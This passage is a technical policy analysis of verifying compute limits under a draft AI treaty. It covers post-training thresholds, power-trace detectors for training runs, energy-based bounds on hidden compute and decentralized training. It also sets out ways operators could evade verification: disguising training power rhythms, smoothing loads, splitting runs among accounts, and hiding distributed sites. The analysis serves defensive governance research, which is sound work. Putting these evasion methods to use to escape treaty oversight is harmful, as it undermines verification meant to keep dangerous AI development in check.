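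If a model learns during deployment, its hash changes with every update and is no longer useful as a simple check. It also becomes unclear what counts as one run. Suppose an operator updates the example model each day on a billion tokens of new text, which takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the updates count as one continuous run, they would pass the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP after 17 days and its post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP after about five and a half months, but if each day counts as a separate run, none would reach either. Recital 111 refers to work before deployment, so its wording doesn't fit this kind of learning well.

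External memory and search can improve a system without changing its weights, so a test based on weight changes would not count those improvements. For example, an agent might record what it learns about a company's software in notes, then read them at the start of each new task. How far such notes can replace training is uncertain.

The same search can also count as either training or inference. During AlphaGo Zero's training, the search for good moves fed into weight updates, so Erben and colleagues would count it as training. If the finished program ran the same search in a match, it would be inference. They also exclude ensembles, in which software chooses among several models' answers, because they think combining models seldom produces abilities that none of them had. The same argument applies to search to a degree, since repeated attempts don't help if the model never succeeds. But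 making a rare success likely may matter as much in practice as a new ability.

### Size floors

The simplest way to avoid regulating harmless work is to exempt runs below a certain size. Under the draft treaty, runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. For the example model, that allows fine-tuning on about 17 billion tokens, enough for a company to adapt a chatbot to its own documents. The threshold also exempts merging and most compression, which take almost no compute.

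Other floors are much higher. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the floor rises with the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, another company could use almost 10²⁶ to modify it before becoming the provider of a new model, which is about a thousand times the draft treaty's limit on post-training. The EU rule determines who has legal duties, so a high floor does less harm there than it would in a ban.

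A floor works well only if small runs bring small gains, and the evidence on that is mixed. Erben and colleagues examine Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers used preference training, which teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones. This training took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, and raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training with about 2 percent of its original compute. That gain is large, but it comes from a single benchmark and a small model.

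DeepSeek-R1 is the more worrying example. Erben and colleagues report that about 20 percent of its compute went to post-training, which made it much better at reasoning. If the total was about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues estimate, post-training took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the draft treaty's limit. But that is only a quarter of the compute used before post-training, so the Commission's one-third rule would not have treated the result as a new model if another company had done the post-training.

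Erben and colleagues propose their own floor: developers need not track in detail minor techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the training compute. They derived the figure from measurement error. An estimate based on the chips (number of chips × peak speed × time × efficiency) differs from one based on the model's size by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the discrepancy to about 1.18. Measurement error may prevent a regulator from measuring anything smaller, but it has no bearing on how much a small run can improve a model. They would therefore let regulators demand a full count for any technique that looked risky. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission place a model in the highest-risk class even if it falls below the compute threshold.

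Any fixed compute threshold also becomes more permissive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²³ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²³ today. Their treaty is meant to hold capabilities down, so its thresholds need to fall as training becomes more efficient. Its technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without approval from the United States and China. Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one captures too many models. They want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it needs to rise as the frontier advances.

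### Counting across a model's descendants

If a limit applies to each run separately, developers can stay under it by dividing the work. Under the draft treaty's wording, ten successive post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would add 9 × 10²³ FLOP to a model without any of them passing the limit. California and New York prevent this by adding the compute from later phases to that of the original run. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then gives it two rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10²⁵ each, the total passes 10²⁶ in the second round.

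Their method would be too strict for a treaty that bans everything above a threshold. A public model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is already over the draft treaty's main limit, so a cumulative count would prohibit even the smallest update. A treaty could instead exclude the original training and, for each model's line of descent, add up all post-training done since the treaty took effect.

Such a count would need a rule for merged branches. Suppose a model receives 3 × 10²² FLOP of post-training and then splits into two versions, each of which receives another 6 × 10²². Each version totals 9 × 10²², just under a limit of 10²³. If someone merges them, Erben and colleagues' method counts the shared part once and each separate part in full, which gives 1.5 × 10²³. The merged model would exceed the limit even though merging took almost no compute. That seems right if the aim is to limit the training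 that a finished model contains.

They are more lenient when a developer combines several trained models into a larger one. They would count only the component with the most compute, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would still count as 10²⁵ FLOP. They concede that developers could use this to hide compute, but say there is no evidence yet that any would. They also leave out experimental branches that the developer discards. That exclusion would be risky in a treaty, because a developer could train 20 versions, keep the best and report a twentieth of the work. The draft treaty is safer because it includes large-scale trials of training settings.

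The main obstacle is record-keeping. A verifier would need to know which earlier models each model was built from and how much compute went into every step. Large companies could keep such records for their own models. Nobody has a complete history of public weights that thousands of people have modified, merged and republished, so the compute count would be most reliable for models that never left a monitored facility.

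### Exemptions for small or harmless updates

Exemptions can be based on the purpose of an update or on the operation that produces it. The draft treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and could allow supervised runs above the main limit. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training done for safety, because the same techniques can also make a model more capable. Operators would also have an incentive to describe their work in whatever terms qualified for an exemption.

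Exemptions are easier to define by operation. A treaty could exempt format changes and compression that use no training data, and the operator could prove its claim by giving the verifier the original file and the conversion procedure. If the procedure is fully specified, repeating it should produce a file with the same hash. LoRA would not deserve a similar exemption merely because it changes few weights, since the size of the added file is a poor guide to the compute used or the skill gained.

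An exemption for learning during deployment would need to track the total compute used across updates. A treaty might allow daily updates without approval until their total reached 10²² FLOP, then require the operator to report them as one run. The service could stay current, and the example model would come under review about every two and a half weeks.

Floors, running totals and exemptions all adjust how much training counts. They don't affect search, written prompts or external memory, which can improve a system without changing its weights and so involve no training to count. A treaty could limit those improvements only by also limiting some inference.

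## What a data center's power use and design reveal

The least intrusive evidence of what a data center's chips are doing comes from outside the computers, from the site's power use and design. A verifier could clamp its own meter around a power cable, so it wouldn't have to trust the operator's hardware, and the meter would record no model weights or customer data.

### Why training pulses and serving averages out

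In a training step, the chips draw high power while they calculate gradients, then less while they exchange them over the network. When tens of thousands of chips train one model, they work in step, so their power rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes this pattern and reports that the swings keep growing. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* reports swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within milliseconds to seconds.

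During inference, servers' power use does not rise and fall in step. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), each server moves between processing prompts at high power, generating tokens at lower power, and idling. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) attributes these changes to individual requests, which differ in length and arrive at different times, so one server's peak tends to coincide with another's lull.

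Swings in a site's power demand grow in proportion to the number of chips if the chips swing in step, but only with the square root of that number if they swing independently. If 10,000 chips each swing by 300 watts, the site's demand swings by 3 megawatts (MW) when they are in step, and typically by about 30 kilowatts (100 × 300 watts) when they are independent.

The power used to serve AI models rises and falls with user demand over the day, but it varies less than the traffic because servers draw a lot of power even when they have little work. Operators can also run other jobs during quiet hours, so steady power use around the clock doesn't necessarily mean that a site is being used for training.

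### What the site itself shows

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as bursty in its power use, extreme in its cooling needs and very demanding of the network, while inference is steadier and has to stay closer to users. These ratings are relative judgments rather than measurements, and a real site shows that they do little to distinguish training from inference.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site that Meta built for about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In addition to an ordinary network at 200 gigabits per second, the site has a separate "back-end" network that connects the chips to one another at 800 gigabits per second each. The back-end network takes 8 to 9 percent of the site's power, which would be a lot for a site that only answered chat requests. But Meta can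 use the cluster for either training or inference, and its planners designed for pretraining because it makes the heaviest demands. An inspector who found such a network would learn that the site could train a large model, but not whether it was doing so.

Cooling is weaker evidence, because a GB200 can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling whatever work it does. Meta put its chips in a traditional air-cooled building, with extra equipment beside the racks to remove heat from the liquid. An inspector looking from the outside could easily mistake such a building for one unsuitable for training.

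Location and storage also don't reliably distinguish training from other computing. A remote site with plentiful power could host inference as well as training, because although a chatbot's users notice delays, a model that reasons for several minutes can run far from the user. A training dataset of ten trillion tokens, at 4 bytes each, takes up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. Video and images need far more, but so do many ordinary cloud services.

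### Tracking the rhythm with a power meter

The power signal reveals more about current use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for a verifier with one meter on a facility's supply. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. In the simulation, a large training run took 90 percent of the peak computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same site with inference in place of the large run.

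Each step of a training run waits for the slowest chip, so the run's pace changes when chips overheat or network links clog. A test for a fixed rhythm therefore works badly. Researchers instead borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a tone as its pitch changes.

The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that best follows a strong, slowly changing frequency:

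- Score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency bins moved) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's strength to the median strength in that frame. The subtraction penalizes paths that jump between unrelated peaks. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of five-minute windows without the large run would cause a false alarm.

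In tests on 200 simulated windows of each kind, the detector found every undisguised run whose pace was steady or wandered moderately, and 96 percent of those whose pace wandered most. A simpler fixed-frequency test found 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of those whose pace wandered moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The simulated steps lasted about a second, so a one-second average blends the high-power and low-power parts of a step. Detection fell to 32 percent with one-second averaging, and to 33 percent with one reading a second. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range. Meta's rack power supplies average over one second and log a value every few seconds, so a verifier could not rely on such records and would need its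 own meter.

The detector also covers only step lengths from about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The pretraining example's 2.4-second steps fall within that range, but a model with twice as many active weights on the same chips would take 4.8 seconds per step and fall outside it, even if nobody were trying to hide the training. A verifier could search for slower rhythms, but would need longer frames.

Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, including a power drop of about 30 percent during synchronization. They built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces. They deliberately made it noisy, but the false-alarm rate could be higher if real serving has more regular rhythms than they assumed. They plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

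### Disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed an operator who knew exactly how the detector worked. They tested eight kinds of disguise:

- irregular pauses between steps
- a drifting pace
- varied amounts of work per step
- shifting step boundaries
- a faster or slower pace
- gentler changes in power
- filled-in dips
- mixing the run with other load

At the various strengths they tried, this gave 46 settings. The detector caught at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of them.

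Irregular pauses hid at most 24 percent of windows, and at that setting training took 159 percent longer. Only varying the work per step hid most windows, 55 percent in one version and 73 percent in another, and neither version slowed the chips.

But both versions made training less efficient. When the researchers trained a small language model with 30 million weights, the first version needed 267 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result. The second, stronger version needed 93 percent more, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the training settings for it.

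A verifier would also watch for longer than five minutes, so the researchers combined evidence from successive windows. For each window, they calculated the share p of harmless windows that would score at least as high, and converted it to a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p). A suspicious window with p = 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the running product of these factors passes 1,000, which keeps false alarms to about one in a thousand harmless runs.

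Within six hours, this test caught every run that used the first version. Within a day, it caught 87 percent of the runs that used the stronger version. Watching longer would not have caught most of the rest, because the evidence against them did not grow on average.

With an overhead of 93 percent, the pretraining example would take 54 days on 5,000 chips instead of 28. That delay might discourage a company, but a government determined to have the model could accept it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, about seven months of progress in training methods would offset the overhead. The overhead may be different for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than the one in the experiment.

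### False alarms and mixed-use sites

The detector responds to a repeating power pattern, whatever produces it. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers more elaborate than the detector on five loads that were not training, including requests sent to a model at regular intervals, a non-AI program with a repeating cycle and a power controller that switched back and forth. Each classifier labeled at least 97 percent of the traces from these loads as training. The researchers warn that bulk evaluations, or servers that only process prompts, might also look like training. An alarm would therefore justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

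Sites where some training is permitted are harder to monitor. If a treaty allows fine-tuning and small runs, the verifier should expect to find the rhythms of training in a compliant site's power use. It would then have to work out which run produced each rhythm and how large that run was.

In the simulation, the detector caught every window even when the main run made up only 20 percent of the computing load. This is limited evidence that it can spot training mixed with other work, because the rest of the load was smaller training and fine-tuning runs, which may have caused some of the alarms. In a separate test, the three classifiers caught every run when unrelated work made up half the load.

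Reinforcement learning would also complicate monitoring, although the researchers did not simulate it. If generation took 15 to 20 minutes and made up 70 to 90 percent of each cycle, the site would resemble a serving site for most of the cycle. Training would last only about two to nine minutes, so many five-minute windows would contain none. If the two stages ran at the same time on different chips, the training rhythm would continue but make up a smaller part of the load, much as it would at each site of a run split among several data centers.

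### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Operators have good reasons to remove these power swings. Nvidia explains that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and that repeated swings can cause resonance and stress equipment. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest-level alert about data centers. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reported that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of the data-center load NERC evaluated would behave during a disturbance.

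Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM, a large US grid operator, submitted separate proposals on computational loads to the federal energy regulator in November. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to connection requirements that would limit how strongly a site's power demand may oscillate. A grid regulator could therefore require an honest operator to suppress the power fluctuations that a treaty verifier wants to measure.

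Operators can smooth power use in several ways. Nvidia added minimum power levels to its GB200 chips and limits on how fast their power use can change. Ardestani and colleagues wrote software that fills the dips with meaningless calculations, which can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. They report that the software removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3 percent.

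*EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more, without changing the software. A meter outside the rack would then detect very little of a power swing that repeats every second. Batteries can similarly smooth the power draw of a whole site, but *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that they cost money and wear out with repeated charging. It proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their power swings partly cancel.

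Smoothing could therefore hide training far more efficiently than varying the work in each step. It is less clear whether Meta's software would defeat the detector. In the simulation, filling in the dips did not hide training, because a weak rhythm can still stand out if it is regular. Meta's engineers wanted to protect the grid, and a ripple too small to affect the grid might still be enough for a verifier to detect training. Running the detector on readings from a smoothed cluster would answer the question, but no one has published such a test.

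Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate batteries large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or measuring the battery, since it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. With a system like *EasyRider*, the meter would have to go inside the rack. If the smoothing happens in the chips or their software, no external meter can record the unsmoothed load, and the verifier would need another signal, perhaps from measurements on individual chips.

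### How much hidden computing a power trace can rule out

A verifier could also ignore the rhythm and ask whether the site used more energy than its declared work should need. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine this approach in a companion paper and find that total energy is a poor measure of total computing:

- Energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

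The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, this energy ranged from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on data that takes more energy to process. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

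Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to exclude. They express it as a multiple of the chip's capacity, meaning the operations it could complete in the same period at full speed in the declared format. Hidden work has to fit within two limits:

- Energy limit = declared share × (highest − lowest cost of declared work) ÷ cost of hidden work + overhead allowance
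- Time limit = (1 − declared share) × speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one

Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work, which used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation on the A100. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so an operator whose work uses the lower one has 1.09 picojoules per operation to spare for hidden work. Hidden 8-bit work could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and run twice as fast. If the operator declares 42 percent of the chip's capacity, energy limits the hidden work to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, where the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about overhead. Time sets the same limit, 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. This is the worst case, because declaring less work would leave less spare energy and declaring more would leave less time.

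The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, because one schedule may not be able to combine all the worst conditions. In tests, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The true maximum on this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, unless the verifier knows more. Each row of the table adds to what the verifier knows in the row above.

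| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work, in chip capacities |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model calculations the researchers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

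The lower bounds depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Verifiers have no reliable way to observe the clock speed today, and without it, re-running the declared work leaves the bound near 1. The 8-bit figures may be too pessimistic for frontier training, which usually relies on 16-bit arithmetic. If the verifier can assume 16-bit hidden work, the first bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66. But the researchers took their readings from the chips' own energy counters, and a facility meter would also record cooling and power conversion losses, which would add uncertainty.

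At a large data center, even a small share of unexplained power can support a lot of computing. Suppose a verifier can account for all but 5 percent of the power at a 100 MW site. The remaining 5 MW could run about 3,600 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the power used by the site's other equipment. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is more than the total in the pretraining example and about eleven times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴, but only about a ninth of the threshold in California and New York.

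A gap of 5 percent would be a good result for a verifier. Meta's planners allowed 10 percent of the power for cooling and other mechanical systems, and on hot days these systems can briefly use more than originally estimated.

The rhythm detector might not find this hidden run either. In the simulation, the main run always used at least 20 percent of the load. The small background training runs used about 1.25 percent each, and the researchers treated them as part of a normal site. At a 100 MW site, a run that small would use roughly 900 chips and could reach 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, nearly three times the draft treaty's ceiling.

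Metering smaller parts of a site would help reveal a small training run. Meta's site has 60 main switchboards of about 3 MW each. If each had its own meter, a 5 MW run confined to two switchboards would account for most of both readings. But the operator could spread the same run across the whole site, which would make it a small part of every reading.

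## Splitting a training run into smaller or distant pieces

An operator can divide a training run among accounts, cloud providers or successive jobs, and each record may then fall below a compute threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. An operator can also spread the run over distant sites, each of which may be too small to draw attention. Structuring takes little engineering and can happen inside one data center, so the remedy is mostly better records. Distant sites have to train one model over slow links, and how well that works depends on training methods that are still improving.

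### Runs divided among accounts and providers

Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could catch most structuring. They expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host a frontier run. Those providers already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Under the proposal, they would also verify each customer's identity and report large jobs to a shared regulator, identifying customers by number instead of name.

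Each provider would first sort its jobs by three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it as training, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10²⁴, so that the pieces of a divided run still exceed it. A program then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, the regulator inspects.

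A developer that wants to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which takes 29,000 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each. If the developer splits the run into 120 consecutive 20-hour jobs, each job uses 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the sorting threshold, but still needs all 29,000 chips. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so low that a frontier run below it would take at least three years. For this run, that threshold would be about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and each job would exceed it about elevenfold.

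If the developer instead rents 2,900 chips from each of ten providers at once, each job comes to 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the sorting threshold. The regulator could then add the ten jobs together if it knew they belonged to one customer.

The scheme works only if each provider can classify its own workloads. Seferis and Fist make this easier by requiring very little precision. They argue that a cheater can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the arithmetic that training needs, so a large run will always exceed some threshold. But large inference jobs exceed the same thresholds. A company that served a chatbot from 29,000 chips would look like a potential trainer, and so might a small customer who rented a few servers with fast links. The sorting step therefore identifies heavy chip users, and inspectors would have to work out which of them were training.

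Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because so few customers can afford frontier training. But under a treaty that permitted inference, the suspicious jobs would include most large commercial AI services, and the regulator would need a reliable workload classifier after all. The case for the scheme is also theoretical so far. Seferis and Fist reason through the ways of cheating and note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

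Seferis and Fist concede that their approach would fail if the pieces of a run could train almost independently, because the regulator would have no data exchange to connect them. One example is a model made of "experts", or specialized parts, that a developer trains separately and combines at the end. They thought this unlikely to work at the frontier, partly because the decentralized experiments they knew of had used only four servers with eight chips each. Later decentralized runs have been much larger.

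### Training with little communication

Ordinary training is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), one exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

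DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. It then sends out the difference between its new weights and its starting weights. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared starting weights, and begin the next round from the result. With 500 steps per round, traffic falls 500-fold, and the original experiments showed only a small loss in performance.

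The loss grows with the number of sites because the copies diverge between exchanges, and their average performs worse than the individual copies would suggest. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight hurts the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of six, though nobody has tried training with that many.

In the 2025 streaming version of DiLoCo, the sites exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels. Combined with 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, this cuts the required bandwidth about 100-fold compared with ordinary training. It also spreads out the traffic. Seferis and Fist expected to recognize distributed training partly by its regular bursts of data, and a steadier flow would make that harder.

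DiLoCo still requires every site to hold the whole model. SWARM, another 2023 method, avoids this by placing different layers at different sites. Each site runs a batch through its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next site, and gradients return along the same path. This works better for larger models because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between sites but quadruples the arithmetic, which leaves more time to send each unit of data.

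*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with a model of 8.6 billion weights split into seven stages. It compressed the traffic between stages about 100-fold and had the copies of each stage average a small part of their weights in the background. Over 40 days, the run used 330 computers, most with consumer graphics chips, and continued as computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized cluster of H100s.

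No participant in that run held the full set of weights. A verifier who inspected one site would find only a few layers of the model and no complete file to compare with an approved hash.

### The largest runs so far

The largest run of this kind by compute appears to be Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained the model's 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links, using a variant of DiLoCo. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

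The sites exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and saved the remainder to add to later updates. This made each update 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits. Exchanging updates only every 30 steps brought the total reduction in traffic to about 4,400-fold. Seferis and Fist had argued that even a thousandfold reduction would leave obvious evidence of training, and they would set their data-exchange threshold "few orders of magnitude" below ordinary training traffic. If that means a factor of 1,000, Covenant-72B's traffic would fall below the threshold.

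| Run | Weights and training tokens | Compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, the Agora run (2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion tokens | About 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 63% of a centralized baseline |

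The percentages for the first two runs count only time lost to communication, not any harm to the model from infrequent, compressed updates, which is harder to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues used different training data from Meta's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

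The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, claiming that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 over 1-gigabit-per-second links. But the number of weights doesn't determine how much compute a run used.

Covenant-72B used about half the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it was much further from the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for decentralized runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last, because volunteers would have to supply the chips. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have completed a run of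 about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

This forecast has little bearing on a government or a rich company, which could buy the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* separates these cases by using "distributed" only for one developer's own data centers and "decentralised" only for community projects. Community projects are also easy to find, since they advertise for participants. Covenant-72B passed its updates through a commercial storage service, and Agora admitted computers through a single gatekeeper.

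A developer that spread the 10²⁶ FLOP run over ten of its own data centers would need 2,900 chips at each, drawing about 4 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If ten copies had the same 1.5-fold efficiency penalty as eight, each site would need about 4,300 chips and 6 megawatts. Splitting the run this way might help a company that can't get enough power in one place, but it would hide little under a treaty that requires registration of any cluster above 16 H100s. Keeping every site to 16 chips would take 1,800 sites, even with no loss of efficiency.

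### Rahman's simulation of hidden sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), by a colleague of Scher's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulates this more extreme case. In the simulation, a well-funded developer keeps each site at or below the computing power of 16 H100s and links the sites at 100 Mbps. The developer has about two years to finish training, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one, even with a treaty slowing progress.

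The simulator multiplies the raw compute by several efficiency factors:

- Effective compute = raw compute × loss from rare exchanges × loss from compression × loss from averaging many copies

Infrequent exchanges cause a loss of 2 to 10 percent, and compression causes a loss of about 1 percent. Averaging usually causes the largest loss, between 10 and 85 percent depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. When several sites share one copy, a further factor accounts for compressing the data that passes between layers.

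A final adjustment accounts for the limited memory of small sites, which can hold only fairly small models. The developer therefore has to train these models on far more text than is efficient. The table's second-to-last column gives the compute that a well-planned run in one data center would need for an equally good model.

| Effective compute | Sites | Chips | Equivalent run in one data center | Hardware cost |
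|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | 31,250 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The draft treaty's ceiling is the easiest to exceed. Two sites with 16 H100s each, drawing about 22 kilowatts per site, could do so within two years. Rahman finds that distributing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP roughly triples its cost. The increase is far larger at 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulated distributed run uses 75,000 chips, while one data center could finish in two years with about 3,900 at the speed assumed above.

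Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as today's frontier systems. The simulation supports this less strongly than it supports the conclusion that thresholds would be broken. After the memory adjustment, the $3.8 billion network yields a model equivalent to a 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and is about a third of its estimate for GPT-5. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh, because developers often choose smaller models trained on extra text to save on inference. That reason justifies moderate overtraining, but this model would train on 51 times the efficient amount of text. Better training methods since GPT-4 would narrow the gap somewhat.

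The larger figures are also uncertain. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The simulation assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and that no site falls behind. Rahman adds that six months would be long enough to pass the thresholds, but that would take at least four times as many chips as the cheapest networks in the table, which only just reach their targets in two years.

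Slowing the connection from 100 Mbps to 10 Mbps would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Rahman nevertheless rejects caps on internet speed, because regulators would have to slow ordinary households' connections to enforce them. Caps inside a monitored data center are more practical. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) used one to catch a small DiLoCo run.

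### What records, registries and ownership rules recover

A regulator that pooled cloud providers' records could detect a run divided among them if it could tell who was behind each account. Seferis and Fist's program examines one customer number at a time, so ten subsidiaries would appear as ten unrelated customers. To prevent this, a treaty could treat companies under common control as one operator and require providers to identify the owners. It could also require adding up the computing used by any jobs that exchange enough data, whoever owns them, although low-communication training makes data exchange a less reliable sign that jobs belong to the same run. Neither rule would do much against a government that controls the providers and certifies the ownership records itself.

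Dividing a run is not evidence of cheating, either. *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026), from CHTC, a computing center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes researchers who split AI training into small pieces and ran them on computers across the United States because they lacked a supercomputer.

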